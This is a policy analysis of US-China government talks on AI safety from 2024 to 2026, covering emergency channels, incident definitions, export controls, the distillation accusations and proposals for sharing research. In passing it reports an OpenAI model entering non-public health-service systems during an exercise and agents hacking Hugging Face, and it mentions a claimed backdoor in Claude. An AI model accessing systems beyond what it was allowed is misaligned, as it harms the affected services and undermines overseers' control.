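*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its adversaries, finds continuing contact more valuable than any single assurance. A country's aims can change as its power grows, so old promises become less reliable over time, and regular meetings give each side newer evidence of the other's intentions. Both sides can also use the meetings to negotiate signals that require more sacrifice, such as inspections, but a series that ends after a few statements loses both benefits.

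Some American critics worry more about what their own side might give away than about insincere delegates. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) warn that participants might pass on useful techniques or reveal how advanced their own country's models are, perhaps deliberately, in the hope of building trust. They suggest sticking to subjects such as red lines, audit practices, possible accidents, and ways to detect abnormal model behavior. They do not consider the risk of spies targeting the participants. A rival would also learn very little about any particular lab from discussing the safer subjects.

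As governments prepared for new official talks, former US officials gave critics a more self-interested reply. They argued that discussing AI safety with China would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. This argument may reassure sceptics in Washington, but their counterparts in Beijing could cite it as a reason not to take part.

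## Government talks and restrictions on exchange since 2024

The scientists at these unofficial meetings can advise their governments, but only the governments can negotiate with each other or change the rules on what their companies may share. American and Chinese officials met about AI in May 2024 and then not again for more than two years. Since May 2026 they have agreed to hold regular talks and open an emergency channel. Over the same period, both governments have made exchange between their labs harder or considered doing so.

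### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official talks took place in Geneva in May 2024, and descriptions of them differ. Sun (2026), at Tsinghua University, writes in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that the officials discussed AI risks, global governance and matters of mutual concern. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a meeting about military uses of AI at which the two teams were badly matched, because the United States sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

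Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that several Chinese agencies, including the science and industry ministries, played supporting roles, so the Chinese side may have had more expertise than the mismatch suggests. Its explanation for the mismatch is that Beijing seemed to see the talks as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, as climate talks once did, while Washington wanted to manage particular risks.

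In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Official US-China talks on AI did not resume under Trump until 2026.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that they had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's summary of the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, soybeans and beef but does not mention AI. However, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plan on television, and Semafor quotes him as saying the talks would be about best practices for keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors".

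*US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported plans for the first official talks of Trump's second term to deal only with AI. The two sides instead discussed AI during trade negotiations in New York, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. On 20 September, Bessent told reporters that the dialogue had been set up and that the two sides might meet again in about two months, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Later that week Trump received Xi in Washington, and the two leaders endorsed both the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

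Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, Udinmwen noted that neither side had explained how this would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Like the nuclear promise of 2024, the agreement came with no public arrangement for checking compliance.

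The governments had also promised another exchange on AI in November, but it is unclear whether this took place. They had announced no date by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and AsiaOne's Reuters report on Shenzhen mentions no separate AI session. Officials may have met privately, or they may have counted the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange.

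### Two accounts of the September agreement

The governments published separate lists of what they had agreed to in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list, and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) quotes the American one.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
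|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To meet on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Emergency channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI incidents |

The lists match closely, partly because both are so short. But the White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless in itself, but it gives outsiders reason to be careful with any agreement that only one government has described.

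The most promising item is the exchange of testing methods. On 10 November Bessent said in New York that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest any official on either side has come to proposing the kind of exchange that rival labs would need. But EconoTimes points out that China's public summary did not include this item. Foreign Minister Wang Yi spoke of the September outcome in terms of making good use of the dialogue and jointly preventing the misuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

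Trump and Xi also seem to want different things from the talks. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

### What would count as an incident

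Participants in the 2023 workshop on confidence-building measures warned that there was no agreed meaning of an AI "incident", and there still isn't one. Neither government has said publicly which events would require an alert, who would staff the channel, or how the other side should respond. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake the other's technical failure for an attack.

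Two events in the summer of 2026 would have been hard to classify under any definition. In June, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face. Neither event was an attack on China, but DeepSeek and Z.ai distribute their models through Hugging Face, so Beijing would have had good reason to want a warning about the July hack.

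The definition also determines what silence means. Suppose that incidents happen at random, and that under a broad definition a government would have six a year to report on average. The chance of a year with nothing to report is then

e^−6 ≈ 0.0025

or about one in 400, so a silent year would be strong evidence that the government was hiding something. Under a narrow definition that produces one incident every two years, the chance is e^−0.5, or about 61%, and a silent year would mean very little. As long as the two governments have no shared definition, neither can tell how suspicious it should be when the other reports nothing.

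Emergency contacts between the two countries have a poor record. Lim and Kok write that in 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Sun told them that agreed contacts and categories of incident would still help both sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis, and would not require the two governments to trust each other first.

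Lim and Kok also point out that private companies have no part in the proposed system. This is a serious gap because OpenAI, not the US government, had the records of what its agents did, and a government can pass on only what the company tells it. Washington had floated asking labs in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). This would include the companies, but each would still decide which of its failures to report.

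A confidential channel has one advantage over publication in Ding's model, where adding such a channel makes a rival less inclined to speed up after a public warning. Neither government has said whether its alerts would contain enough technical detail to have this effect.

### Publication as the easier legal route

American export rules make it easier to publish information than to share it privately. The Export Administration Regulations cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. They generally do not apply to information freely available to the public, such as a journal article or a paper on an open website. A company may need a licence to send controlled technology privately to a Chinese lab, or even to explain it to a visiting Chinese researcher in California, since the rules can treat that conversation as an export.

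Much safety research is probably not controlled, but an American company planning a private exchange of test methods would want its lawyers to confirm this. Posting the same methods online would avoid most of that trouble. Publication is therefore the easiest legal route, though it lets everyone read the material, including criminals. It works well for general methods but is a poor way to share the questions in a biological weapons test or the details of a weakness in a company's monitoring, which are the kinds of evidence a rival would find most convincing.

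The US government has also applied export controls to finished models. In June 2026 it used them against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which left the market for weeks, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Chinese open-weight models were exempt from the government's "voluntary framework" for new models, so in the United States they faced fewer restrictions than American ones. The government has not published the framework, so Chinese labs cannot read the rules to learn what checks an American model has passed.

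Since 2022, China has required companies to pass a government security assessment before sending abroad any data that the authorities class as important. In July 2026 Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese authorities were also discussing curbs on overseas access to the country's most capable models, while the United States was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models.

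Chinese curbs on access to the country's models would probably damage confidence more than American limits on their use. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, American evaluators would have to query the models through a company's service, as Chinese evaluators already must with the best American models. An American rule against commercial use would not necessarily stop a government laboratory from downloading a model. A complete end to open releases seemed unlikely, however, because Xi was promoting China as the champion of open-source AI that same month.

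Security suspicions have already cut off some access to AI models. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Semafor.

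Individual Chinese and American researchers also have fewer and fewer opportunities to deal with each other directly, according to Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua. They need to be able to compare methods without fearing that a good-faith discussion will make later travel or academic exchange more difficult. Xiao recommends meeting online or in third countries.

### The distillation accusations

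After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, White House officials publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, formally accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation. The agencies said the firms, which included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness".

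Lim and Kok report that the Chinese government called the accusation "groundless". When Bessent suggested sanctions against Chinese AI companies, China's commerce ministry alleged double standards and "AI hegemonism", according to Xiao. Replies from the six companies are harder to find. DeepSeek's denial to *Nature*'s referees in 2025 concerned an older model, R1.

An American company can see which accounts have sent its model suspiciously large numbers of questions, but not what happened to the answers. A Chinese developer knows what it trained on, but the American company cannot inspect that data. An investigator would need both sets of records to determine whether the developer trained on the answers, and neither side has much reason to share its own.

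The dispute gives American labs a reason to reveal less of how their models reason. Outside researchers can search long records of a model's reasoning for deception or dangerous intentions, but rivals can also train their own models on those records. DeepSeek's experiments with R1 showed how valuable such training material can be.

The possibility of sanctions gives Chinese labs a reason to say less about their training data. A company might now leave out an admission like DeepSeek's that its data included text written by OpenAI's models, even if the text was included by accident.

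Results on dangerous capabilities have also become riskier to publish. The export controls on Mythos came two months after Anthropic announced what the model could do. Whether or not the announcement led to the controls, another company could conclude that it is safer to say little. A Chinese developer that publishes high scores on cyberattack tests gives American officials evidence for restricting its models. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

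The effect on readers depends on which labs stop publishing. Suppose fear of sanctions cuts the publication rates in the earlier example from 80% to 20% for labs that test for dangerous abilities, and from 60% to 15% for labs that don't. A report would still raise a reader's confidence that the lab runs such tests from 50% to 57%, but there would be only a quarter as many reports. Labs that test have more to disclose, so fear might deter them more. If only 15% of them published, compared with 20% of the others, a report would lower the reader's confidence to 43%.

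### Proposals for the talks

The most modest proposal is "AI safety in parallel", from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes that each country reduce the risks from its own AI for its own security, whatever the other does. Officials would meet to share warnings about new threats and methods of testing for dangerous abilities, and to learn what precautions the other side was taking. Binding agreements would be welcome but not necessary. Sheehan opposes any bargain in which China does more on safety in return for American chips, because a government is unlikely to do difficult safety work well as a half-hearted concession.

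CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 may have encouraged Z.ai to publish cyberattack scores for GLM-5.3. If so, the tests led a Chinese company to be more open without any agreement between the US and Chinese governments.

The talks are supposed to build each side's confidence that the other understands the risks. Sheehan does not expect either side to take the other's word, but argues that conversation often makes it "abundantly clear" whether people have thought seriously about a danger. This is plausible when the right people attend, but getting them to attend was a problem in Geneva. People who understand a risk may also be dishonest about it. The Soviet doctors who visited the United States in 1988 knew a great deal about anthrax, yet gave a false account of Sverdlovsk. A well-informed Chinese or American official could likewise give a convincing description of a test that no lab had run.

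Deciding what to share would also be difficult. Sheehan suggests that Americans should want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. The principle is sensible, but evaluators have no agreed unit for measuring safety gains. Measures of capability gains can also be misleading, as the history of training on human feedback shows. When the details seem too risky to share, Sheehan proposes that officials discuss their general approach to testing instead.

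Xiao wants a more regular arrangement, including a joint technical working group on evaluation methods, testing before release and incident reporting. Agencies in both countries would also name emergency contacts. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, similarly suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Xiao criticises Washington for expanding sanctions while proposing talks, and Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda of its own.

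Xiao also advised against new restrictions just before a dialogue. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The meeting went ahead, but such restrictions may still discourage the technical work, and neither government has announced a working group of the kind Xiao described.

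A lack of suitable officials may be as much of an obstacle as a lack of trust. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and act on the results, leaders can create only "a channel rather than a process". So far, a treasury secretary and a vice-premier responsible for the economy have led the talks. Both countries have the necessary expertise, the United States in CAISI and China in places such as Shanghai AI Lab. The governments could probably make more progress by having those evaluators meet than by arranging another summit.

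### A joint promise to publish

The Center for American Progress made the proposal closest to using scientific publication as reassurance. Before the September talks, it recommended that both countries commit to publishing their latest research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and control. It argued that better methods give no lasting competitive advantage, and that hiding them makes it more likely that someone else will build an uncontrollable system. Even if only the American side kept the commitment, Chinese developers could use the research to make safer open-weight models, which people use worldwide.

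This is a good reason to publish, but a promise to do so would be hard to check. If a lab kept its best control method secret, nobody outside would notice. Form C of the Biological Weapons Convention has the same weakness. Companies may also believe that safety work gives them a commercial advantage, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest.

The think tank's proposal to begin with a briefing on the Hugging Face hack looks stronger. American officials would explain what happened and take questions from the Chinese side. The report quotes Helen Toner, a co-author of the CSET brief on costly signals, who thinks one way to influence China is "to honestly show what we're observing". An embarrassing account of an American failure would be easier to believe than a statement of good intentions, and some Chinese officials could compare it with what Hugging Face and other outsiders had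 seen.

Chinese state television set out two conditions for talks shortly before they began. It wanted the governments to distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition. It also wanted the United States to show first that its rules worked on its own companies, for instance by investigating Anthropic and subjecting some of its practices to third-party audits. The Center for American Progress considers the second condition mostly met, citing state investigations of OpenAI and an Illinois law that requires independent audits. That assessment is generous, because the audits do not start until 2028 and the federal framework is still secret.

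The governments delivered about two of the five results the think tank had hoped for from September. They agreed on an emergency channel and a month for the next exchange. They did not publicly define a "genuine security threat" or commit to publishing safety research. They issued separate lists instead of a joint statement about losing control of AI.

### Confidential disclosure, and the case against talking

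Governments could also tell each other things that they would never publish. *The Closing Window* proposes this for data-centre locations and news of internal capabilities. There is a precedent in the six secret test yields that the Soviet Union gave the United States, which American officials could compare with their own seismic records. An American or Chinese agency might similarly check a declared data centre using satellite pictures and estimates of its power use, but it would have no such independent record of what an unreleased model can do. Data centres would therefore be the better place to start if the governments tried this in stages. The two governments have not yet defined an incident, so even that first stage is a long way off.

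Some American politicians think the talks are a mistake. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he doubted China was a trustworthy partner and thought a dialogue would probably involve "intellectual property theft". The disagreement does not follow party lines. James Lankford, a Republican, supported the talks, and Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted details.

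The theft argument is strongest against joint testing, in which an American lab might have to show a Chinese one its best techniques, but it is weak against the talks held so far. The distillation alleged by American agencies would not have required diplomatic contact, because a company can collect a model's answers through accounts on a commercial service. Officials who discuss how to classify an incident, or whom to call about one, reveal much less than those answers do.

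Blumenthal's doubt about trust is harder to answer. Supporters such as Sheehan and Xiao reply that the talks do not depend on trust. That is true of an emergency channel, because a government can use one to ask a question without believing everything it hears. A promise to keep humans in charge of military AI or to test models before release depends more on trust, and neither government has publicly accepted any arrangement that would reveal whether either had broken such a promise.
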